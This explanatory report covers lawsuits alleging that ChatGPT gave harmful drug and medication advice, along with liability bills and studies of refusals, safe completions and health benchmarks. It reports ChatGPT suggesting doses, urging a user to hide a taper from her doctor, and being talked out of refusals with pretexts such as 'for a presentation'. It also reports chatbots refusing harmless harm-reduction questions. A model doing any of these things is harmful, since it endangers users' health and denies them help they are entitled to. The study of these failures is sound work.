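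Two of the three groups behind the Nelson suit also represent Winters, together with an institute at Temple University. He makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. He accuses OpenAI of exploiting what it knew about his religious beliefs to keep him using ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also names ten unidentified OpenAI employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants. Plaintiffs in California often sue unnamed people so that they can add the names later. Investors are an unusual choice, though, because owning part of a company doesn't normally make someone liable for what it does.

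According to CBS News, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. It said the same about Nelson's case.

The alleged failure resembles one in the Nelson case, where ChatGPT reportedly never told Nelson to get medical help on his last night. Winters is better placed to prove that the failure caused harm. He is alive and can testify about why he stayed home. Doctors can usually treat an embolism with blood thinners once they find it, and he had six weeks in which they might have done so, while Nelson may have had only a few hours. OpenAI can still ask why a man with serious symptoms relied on a chatbot for that long.

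### Bowen Wan

Wan, a Chinese national living in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her cut her dose from 400 milligrams toward zero and reassured her about warning signs. She had lost her job and was lonely. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, several times as many as Nelson sent at his peak.

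She died in early 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Her parents sued in a California state court on October 27. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they claim ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine when it designed the tapering schedule. They also allege that it advised her to hide the change from her doctor, according to *'डॉक्टर को भूल जाओ, मैं सही सलाह दूंगा'* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it had removed the model in question from the app, according to the same report.

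The doctors in the New York Times report considered the reduction unsafe. Gradually taking a patient off lamotrigine can be reasonable, and doctors sometimes do it, usually after years without a seizure. But for someone with severe epilepsy, a reduction risks bringing seizures back, and frequent convulsions are the main known risk factor for this kind of death.

Nelson's toxicology report identifies the drugs that killed him, but nobody has published proof that he took the Xanax because ChatGPT suggested it. If Wan's chats contain a written schedule and her pharmacy records match it, her parents can show fairly easily that she followed the advice. Proving that the taper caused her death will be harder, because doctors diagnose sudden unexpected death in epilepsy only when an autopsy finds no other cause, and the condition also kills people who take their medication as prescribed. Her parents'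 experts would have to argue that the taper made her death much more likely.

### David Rosenthal

Rosenthal's suit has the fewest public details. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports his allegations that ChatGPT helped him select medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. He went to the hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. That timing fits his claim that the advice harmed him, but he could also have turned to ChatGPT because he was already becoming ill. His medical records from before he started using it would help show which explanation is right.

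The involvement of Rosenthal's doctor also lets OpenAI argue that a user who follows a chatbot's advice over a doctor's has at least heard the better advice. OpenAI can't make that argument about Nelson's last night. The family of someone like Wan could respond that ChatGPT had encouraged her not to involve her doctor.

As of early December 2026 there were no reported rulings in any of the three cases.

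### What the later suits add to the Nelson case

California courts sometimes let a jury hear about other accidents involving the same product, as evidence that it was defective or caused the harm, if the circumstances were similar enough. The Nelson family could point out that ChatGPT allegedly gave dosing advice to Wan and Rosenthal, as it did to Nelson, and that its alleged reassurance about Wan's warning signs resembles its May 17 reply about Nelson's blurred vision.

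A judge might still find the cases too different. Tapering an epilepsy drug over months raises different medical questions from mixing kratom and Xanax in one night, and the users may not all have had the same model. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger when Nelson died, his family would also need incidents that the company learned of before May 31, 2025. Wan's death came too late for that. Her own parents may have a stronger argument that OpenAI knew, since SFGATE had asked the company about Nelson's death by early January 2026.

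Four lawsuits are also poor evidence of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, because lawyers choose the worst outcomes they can find among its millions of users. The suits make it harder to dismiss Nelson's experience as peculiar to one user's drug questions, but their claims are still unproven, and largely the same lawyers filed two of the suits.

### How the Raine case differs

Adam Raine was a California high school student who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the fall of 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, seven weeks before Nelson, after months of conversations with GPT-4o about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

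Raine told ChatGPT that he wanted to die, whereas Nelson asked how to avoid an overdose and, on his last night, how to relieve nausea. That difference helps Nelson's family argue causation but makes it harder for them to show that OpenAI had notice of the danger. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content. A question about Xanax and an upset stomach would not obviously have triggered a system designed to detect suicidal language.

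Raine was also a minor, while Nelson was an adult. Courts and legislators are more willing to protect children, and OpenAI can argue more easily that an adult was responsible for his own choices. Several of the company's later safeguards depend on age, including the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. These cover teenagers under 18, so they would not have helped Nelson even if they had existed while he was alive. Turner-Scott would have had no right to see her adult son's chats.

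### Where the Nelson case stands

Tech Justice Law expects its suits to join the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco (JCCP 5431). In a June 2026 press release, it said that several recently filed suits would probably be added to the original 12. The Nelson family had sued a month earlier. In an October 18 article, Bernard and Hendrix counted the family's suit among a dozen complaints that Tech Justice Law had brought in California before that week. Many of the dozen had joined the coordinated cases by then, but the article did not specify which.

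The Nelson case has therefore probably been coordinated with the others or is waiting to be, but no published source confirms this. OpenAI supported coordination from the start, so it is unlikely to oppose adding this case.

Press coverage up to December 1, when KQED reported on the coordinated suits, doesn't mention a hearing date, trial date or settlement talks in the Nelson case, or name the judge handling it. If the case is in the coordinated group, its next important ruling may come in another plaintiff's suit. Judges with many similar cases often decide the shared legal questions first and then choose a few representative cases for early trials. The verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

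The Nelson case would once have been an odd choice for an early trial, because the group is mostly about suicide and mental health crises. New filings still tend to be about these problems. The three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on October 16 concern the suicide of a 15-year-old boy and two people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. But Winters is also suing in San Francisco, and Wan's parents and Rosenthal may join him in the group, so the judge could reasonably want at least one trial about medical advice. The Nelson case would be a strong candidate because it is older than the other three medical-advice suits.

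### The state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms the suits list include dangerous medical advice, suicide, violence and delusions. The suits also criticize OpenAI for safeguards that users can easily get around.

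The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one investigation than eight. The states could still put more pressure on OpenAI than a single family can. A state suing over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Nelson case. The states can also demand internal documents about safety testing. The Nelson family would have no automatic right to them, but some could become public at a trial, and the family's lawyers would then know what to ask for.

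### Turner-Scott's testimony to Congress

Turner-Scott took her son's story to Congress in September 2026. NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), dated September 18, reports that she asked lawmakers who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice. The item doesn't name the committee or the hearing.

A year before her appearance, on September 16, 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Matthew Raine, whose prepared statement is in the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). A mother who had sued Character.AI also testified. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, had asked executives from Meta and other companies to appear, but they declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*.

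Like Mathrubhumi, NDTV reports that ChatGPT told Nelson the drugs were safe. Turner-Scott's written statement or a transcript would show whether she put it that way herself. Her exact words could matter in court because OpenAI's lawyers can question a plaintiff about her earlier public statements. They would certainly compare any claim that ChatGPT called the mix safe with the warnings in the logs.

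### Federal liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would settle much of Turner-Scott's question. Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025, two weeks after the hearing with Raine's father. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

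Lawmakers were still proposing new ways to sue AI companies a year later. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, although their main worry was cyberattacks by AI agents. A week later, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan on catastrophic risks the same day. Both proposals came within three weeks of the reports of Turner-Scott's testimony, but the timing is weak evidence that she prompted either.

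The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members of the next Congress would have to reintroduce any of these proposals that haven't passed by then. A new law might not help the Nelson family, because Nelson died in 2025 and federal courts, like California's, presume that new statutes don't apply to earlier events.

### State laws and the case against them

California already has one chatbot law that lets injured people sue. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and allows damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect after Nelson's death, and a company could comply with it fully and still have a chatbot that recommends Xanax to someone who has taken kratom.

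McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. How a law defines the chatbots it covers would matter a great deal in a case like Nelson's. ChatGPT was his homework helper, his search engine and, by his mother's account, his best friend, so a law that covered only chatbots sold as companions might not apply to it.

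A broader objection is that AI companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of state rules. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that Congress should act promptly to create a clear national framework for AI. Thierer is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

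The objection has some force against detailed rules on how a chatbot must behave, since a company would struggle to run a different ChatGPT in each state. It is weaker against liability for injuries, since car and drug makers already sell nationally while facing injury suits under every state's laws. Congress could set a minimum national standard and leave state injury claims alone, or it could replace those claims, and that choice would matter more to future families than whether a national framework existed.

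Liability can also make a company too cautious. If OpenAI had to pay for every harmful answer but earned nothing extra from helpful ones, it might find it cheapest to stop answering difficult health questions, including those from people who would otherwise get no advice. A negligence standard reduces that problem because a company that took reasonable care wouldn't have to pay. Strict liability, which the AI LEAD Act's supporters and the Nelson family both want in some form, would leave more of the problem in place.

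## Whether ChatGPT should refuse questions about drugs

To make OpenAI more cautious, the family is seeking both damages and a court order that would require ChatGPT to refuse questions about illicit drugs and end conversations during a medical crisis. Nelson's history contains evidence for both sides of the debate over refusals. ChatGPT's drug advice to him got worse after it stopped refusing, but when it refused his first kratom question, he learned nothing about the risk.

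### The case for fixed refusals

A judge, a parent or an OpenAI engineer can easily check whether ChatGPT refuses a question about a drug by typing it in. Checking whether an answer is careful enough takes far more work, because its safety depends on the drug, the amount, the person's tolerance and whatever else they have taken.

A ban on the whole topic would also have kept ChatGPT from gradually becoming more permissive in Nelson's chats. He would not have gotten help with combining Xanax and cannabis in February 2025 by changing one adjective, and ChatGPT could not have congratulated him on his plans in May.

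Some drug questions also have no well-researched answer. Eleveld, the AI regulation advocate, told SFGATE that AI health products should use only vetted information and not answer without it. Good research on kratom in humans is scarce, so a chatbot that followed his rule could have given Nelson little information about how much was safe.

In practice, users can talk a language model out of a refusal. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got ChatGPT to answer questions it had just refused by saying they were asking for a friend or for a presentation. To prevent this, OpenAI would probably need a separate filter that checks messages outside the model. A filter that blocked every mention of Xanax would also block patients asking about their own prescriptions, while users could still get past one that considered context by giving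 a plausible excuse.

### The harm-reduction case against them

Refusing to discuss a drug doesn't stop anyone from taking it. Nelson's reply to the 2023 refusal, that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, suggests that he still meant to take the kratom. Nobody has reported whether he did, or where he looked for information next.

Virdi's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose* quotes several people who work in drug education and harm reduction. Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who founded the education group Know Drugs, argues that young people stop trusting institutions that only tell them not to use drugs, and keep looking for information without an adult to guide them. Joshua White, who founded a support line for people having psychedelic experiences, says that someone with severe social anxiety might find it comforting to talk to a machine.

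Refusals can also withhold information that makes drug use less dangerous. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from crushed tablets before a person injects them. Using these filters is associated with fewer infections. Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek R1 refused to explain how to use one. DeepSeek also wrongly discouraged people from using filters at all, which could lead someone who was going to inject anyway to do so without one.

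These critics' objection to silence about drugs is compatible with the family's objection to what ChatGPT told Nelson. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, a harm-reduction educator, told Virdi it was a misconception that harm-reduction workers "can safely give people dosing advice". White said that chatbots validate people endlessly, while a human has some sense of when validation is dangerous. Hashemi wants young people to get honest information but worries about their getting it from chatbots.

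### Answers between refusal and full advice

ChatGPT could have answered Nelson's last question usefully without suggesting a dose. It could have told him that Xanax on top of that much kratom might stop his breathing, asked whether he had been drinking, and told him to wake his mother and call poison control or 911. A rule that allowed ChatGPT to warn people and tell them where to get help, but not how much to take, would permit that answer. The rule would deny dosing advice to people determined to take a drug, though according to Kellye, harm-reduction workers can't safely give it either.

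Such a rule works only if ChatGPT gives the warning instead of the instructions. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's chats and found that ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity and then gave a detailed plan for it, according to PBS. ChatGPT did the same in its May 31 reply to Nelson.

ChatGPT could also respond differently once a user shows signs of addiction. After its memory had recorded Nelson's drug problem, it could have brought up treatment and stopped helping him plan or strengthen a high, while still answering questions about dangerous mixtures and overdose symptoms. This would have affected the tolerance programs and the cough-syrup plan as well as the final conversation.

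The note might be wrong, or the user might be a nurse or a worried parent who often asks about drugs. Users might also learn to hide their drug use, and ChatGPT would then lack the information it most needed. Refusing every drug question from people with an addiction would be especially bad, since they are among the most likely to take the drug anyway.

OpenAI has already told its models to take extra care with users under 18 on several subjects, including "dangerous activities and substances". A rule for minors would not have covered Nelson, who was an adult.

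### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after Nelson died, using a new method to train it to handle risky questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), by OpenAI researchers who helped make the change, explains it. The older method trained a model to either answer a request fully or refuse it, based mainly on what the user seemed to intend.

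That made answers depend too much on how a request was worded. In one example, the researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded more threatening, although both versions asked for the same information. Nelson's success with "moderate amount" looks like a related but milder failure.

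With safe completions, the model learns to judge what its answer would enable someone to do. It has three options:

- Answer fully if the request is harmless.
- Give general information without operational detail if the subject is restricted.
- Decline, briefly explain why and suggest something safer if even a partial answer would break the rules.

The model first learns from example answers that another model produced with OpenAI's safety rules in front of it. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own answers from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*), and multiplies the two to get the reward:

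*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a very helpful answer that seriously breaks the rules might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers good alternatives might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for being as useful as it can within the rules, and gives little reward for the kind of curt refusal Nelson got in 2023.

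OpenAI rewrote its rules on illicit behavior so that they depend on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which it calls "meaningful facilitation", rather than on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For instance, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate but may not give a working guide. It should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

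This threshold only partly fits drug questions like Nelson's. Leaving out details makes an answer about stealing a car safer. But someone who has just taken kratom and is considering Xanax needs a specific warning about combining the two drugs, and vague advice to be careful could harm that person. The reward depends on whether the answer follows OpenAI's content rules and how useful it is, with no separate score for whether its medical claims are correct.

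OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5, so they can't explain why ChatGPT became more willing to discuss drugs with Nelson in 2024, when he was using GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's results for illicit requests

Yuan and colleagues tested the new method, safe completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. An AI grader checked four answers to each prompt. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The one trained with safe completions again did better on unclear requests, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behavior.

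People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each comparison.

| Models compared | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with safe completions | 90% | 56% |
| o3 with refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| Smaller model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Smaller model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. GPT-5 also gave half as many answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. That is decent evidence that a model can refuse less without giving more dangerous answers, at least for illicit requests as a whole. But those requests include hacking and biological weapons, and the researchers give no separate figure for drugs. They chose reviewers for their record on office-type work, and many such people would not know that a modest amount of Xanax is dangerous after kratom.

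OpenAI also tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. In an October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers to jailbreaks about illicit activity and nonviolent crime had risen from 92.6% in the August version to 95.7%. This category too covers much more than drugs, and a model could pass all of these tests and still mishandle a plain question about nausea.

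### What OpenAI's current rules ask for

OpenAI's published principles lean against refusing whole topics. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company commits to giving ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It says some harmful requests call for either a refusal or a safe completion. It also treats a wrong medication dose as a mistake in carrying out a task, and says models should guard against such mistakes by checking their reasoning and expressing uncertainty.

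The document also states that personalization should never override its firmer rules, although a user's history can override its weaker guidelines. A note in memory that Nelson was interested in drugs might therefore change ChatGPT's tone but should not unlock advice that those firmer rules forbid. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can and can't do, but none about drugs. A model that was clear about its limits might well have told Nelson that it could not judge whether Xanax was safe for him.

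OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban illicit activities and unlicensed tailored advice, but they do not clearly forbid a person from asking whether two drugs are dangerous together.

OpenAI has also signaled that it wants fewer restrictions for adults. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports that Altman wrote in the fall of 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. An order requiring fixed refusals would instead make ChatGPT more restrictive.

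### Tests with teenage accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran the best-known test of ChatGPT on drug questions, which had two parts. In the first, researchers opened free accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds and had conversations of up to two hours with GPT-4o. One of the three, Brad, wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT gave him a personalized plan for getting drunk. After 12 minutes it advised him on doses for mixing substances, and after 40 minutes it explained how students hide being drunk at school.

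ChatGPT also wrote Brad an hour-by-hour schedule for a party that combined alcohol with several drugs, and offered to make him a "custom hype playlist". These responses closely resemble Nelson's cough-syrup conversation, but Brad's account was new, so ChatGPT evidently could respond enthusiastically to a user's drug plans without 18 months of stored history. This is some evidence that the main problem was GPT-4o itself rather than memory.

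For the second part, the researchers sent 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times each through OpenAI's API and labeled each answer by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behavior. Of the 400 answers about substance abuse, 198 (50%) were harmful. ChatGPT seems to have done worse in the teenage accounts, where it gave a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts. Through the API, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to only 36, even with 20 attempts at each.

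The 50% figure combines very different answers. One prompt asked which drugs make people feel happy. The answer was a list that included ecstasy, cocaine and opioids, and the researchers counted it as harmful, though a health textbook might contain the same list. The party schedule was much worse, and the percentage can't show how many of the 198 answers were like it.

The group repeated the exercise in October 2025 to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. According to Quinn, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 52 for GPT-4o. A difference of 11 answers could easily be due to chance. The models differed more in how often they offered follow-up suggestions, which GPT-5 did in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%.

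### Academic studies and newer models

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues reran 30 of the group's prompts, 10 of them about substance use, on three versions of GPT-5. They sent each prompt 100 times, then added that the request was for a presentation. An AI judge graded the answers. They also tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work.

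| Model | Harmful answers on substance use | Harmful after the presentation excuse | First answers with a follow-up suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 43% | 92% |
| Ash | 9.9% | 8.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.1 did considerably worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the difference, so the results do not show steady progress. Ash's low scores suggest that a developer can train a model to avoid these answers. However, the researchers had an interest in that result, and the test did not penalize Ash for any useful information it withheld. OpenAI has released newer models since, including GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so the figures are at best a rough guide to ChatGPT today.

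These results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier test. Across all three subjects, an average of about 20% of GPT-5's answers were harmful before testers said the information was for a presentation, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found 53%. The prompts overlapped, so much of the gap probably comes from the settings and from who graded the answers. Neither result directly contradicts OpenAI's figures, because a campaign group can count a general overview of a drug as harmful while OpenAI counts it as a successful safe completion.

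Choo and colleagues, by contrast, measured whether chatbots gave drug users complete and accurate safety information. In July 2025, they used new accounts to ask four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters and local services in the Australian state of Victoria. They scored the answers out of 60 against material from harm-reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT with GPT-4o 77%, DeepSeek 22% and Llama 18%.

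ChatGPT's answers were generally good, but it made a mistake that could matter by recommending a syringe that the researchers considered too small for dissolving many tablets properly. The two team members who scored the answers knew which chatbot had written each one. The researchers also asked no follow-up questions, so their results don't show how ChatGPT behaves after hours of conversation, when Nelson got some of his worst advice.

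Scores depend heavily on the test used. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test and close to zero on Choo and colleagues' test. A better test would give points for specific warnings, deduct them for giving doses or encouraging drug use, and include legal products such as kratom.

None of these studies measured what happened to people who read the answers. The teenagers were fictional, and both academic teams graded only the text of the answers. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, an April 2026 review of addiction care, reports no known study that evaluates language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools in that field. So there is no direct evidence on whether refusals or careful answers lead to fewer overdoses.

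A controlled experiment would be difficult because fatal overdoses are rare among chatbot users, and researchers could not ethically give some people advice they believed to be dangerous. But OpenAI could learn a good deal from its own records, including how often people reword a drug question after a refusal, how often they leave, and how often they come back to say they took the drug anyway.

### Ending conversations automatically

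The May 17 overdose report is the best argument for cutting off a conversation in a medical crisis. If the chat had ended after ChatGPT's first reply, which urged Nelson to get help, he would not have spent the next ten hours getting advice on his Xanax tolerance and reassurance about his eyesight.

But he could have opened a new chat within seconds, and unless ChatGPT carried the warning over, the new chat would have started without it. The friend might also have had urgent questions, such as what to tell an ambulance dispatcher or what to do if Nelson stopped responding. Similarly, a chatbot that recognized an emergency and ended the chat would fail a parent whose child had swallowed pills.

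On May 31, the harder task would have been recognizing the crisis. Nelson's question was calm, and a system that reacted only to words like "overdose" would probably have let the conversation continue.

OpenAI can interrupt a user's access to ChatGPT. On November 16, 2026, it announced warnings and temporary pauses in access as part of its work against child sexual abuse, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. Those pauses are meant to stop people from harming others. Locking out someone who may be dying carries a different risk, because that person may be talking only to ChatGPT.

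Ash uses a gentler method for suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues describe a separate program that reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk of suicide. The conversation continues under closer monitoring for up to five turns. In a test on 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed that the program had missed signs of suicide or self-harm in 80, though the chatbot itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of those. The clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged, so the program may have missed more. Nobody has reported a similar test for overdoses.

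A version for drug emergencies could keep the chat open but limit it to getting help until the danger had passed. On May 17, ChatGPT could then have kept answering the friend's questions about symptoms and ambulances while refusing to discuss tolerance or taking more Xanax.

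## The request to pause ChatGPT Health

The family also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent third parties certify that it is safe. OpenAI announced the product on January 7, 2026, seven months after Nelson died. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI's business practices haven't changed, so the new product could endanger users in the same way. Scott Winters, the former Florida pastor, made a similar request on July 22. OpenAI began offering the product to the US public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026).

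### What the product does

ChatGPT Health began as a separate area of ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, appointments or exercise. OpenAI first offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and would support doctors' care, not replace it. But it said physicians had helped shape how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, a judgment close to the one a triage nurse makes.

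In July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to US adults on the web and iPhones, including those with free accounts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate area, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, by default after asking permission. Press reports through early December don't mention a ruling on either pause request or say that OpenAI has withdrawn the product, so it is presumably still available.

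The redesign makes a pause harder to define. A judge could order OpenAI to disconnect users' records, but users could still ask ChatGPT the same medical questions. That order wouldn't have affected Nelson's conversations, because he asked his questions in ordinary ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law describes the family's request as covering "healthcare-related products", which might include more than connected records.

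### What the 40 million figure counts

The complaint's figure of more than 40 million daily health users is for ChatGPT as a whole, although PPC Land's timeline of the case attributes it to ChatGPT Health. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which Axios covered in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

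OpenAI counted 40 million people worldwide who send ChatGPT a healthcare question on a given day. Their questions include ones about bills and insurance, so many of them aren't asking for medical advice. *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, mistakenly treats them all as Americans. Neither of OpenAI's announcements about ChatGPT Health gives the number of people using it.

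### HealthBench

OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a test it published on May 12, 2025, less than three weeks before Nelson died. The test contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for judging the model's next reply and gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10 points. Another AI model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points the reply earns, divided by the most it could have earned:

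score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points

If physicians had written criteria for scoring replies to Nelson's last question, they might have given 10 points for warning that the mix could stop his breathing, 7 for asking what else he had taken, 3 for clear language and −9 for suggesting a dose of Xanax. A clear reply that suggested a dose without giving the warning or asking what else he had taken would earn 3 − 9 = −6 points out of a possible 20, or −30%.

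OpenAI also selected 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly, so that better models would still have room to improve on the test. It calls this set HealthBench Hard.

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0% |
| o3 | 60% | 32% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 67% | 46% |

GPT-4o's 32% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of its answers that were right. Its 0% means that the points it lost for bad content at least canceled out the points it gained, because OpenAI reports an average below zero as zero. It doesn't mean that every answer was dangerous. The hard set also exaggerates how often a model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose it for its difficulty.

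These scores help the family's negligence claims more than its request for a pause. When OpenAI published the test, it knew that GPT-4o did far worse on health questions than o3, a model it also offered. But the 32% score is for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Nelson used a later one.

According to PPC Land, the complaint also says that a newer model didn't reach a 70% success rate on "realistic" conversations. This claim probably refers to GPT-5's score of 67%, which is a share of points rather than a success rate.

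Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, handled health questions when the product opened to the US public. OpenAI said in July that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of challenging health tasks. It gave no scores in that announcement, so the claim doesn't show how well the models performed. OpenAI also designed the test and reports the results, so HealthBench is a poor substitute for the independent certification the family wants.

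### The triage stress test

The complaint's main independent evidence comes from researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, who began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI announced it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without measurements such as lab results, for a total of 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine.

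The researchers sent each case to ChatGPT Health 16 times, for 960 responses in all. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already decided the right level for each case, or two acceptable levels if the case was borderline. The table covers the 480 responses to cases with only one right level.

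| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | n/a | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | n/a |

The complaint cites the last row as evidence that ChatGPT misses more than half of emergencies. But those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Its error rate across all six emergencies was about 17%, but that figure also depends heavily on which emergencies the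 researchers picked.

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of responses when a remark that might sway the answer was included, compared with 3% when it wasn't. About half of the changes were toward less urgent care. Race, gender and trouble getting care made no statistically significant difference, although there were too few errors to rule out an effect of race.

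A separate check of ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguards included a scenario in which a patient had thought of a way to die. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included test results.

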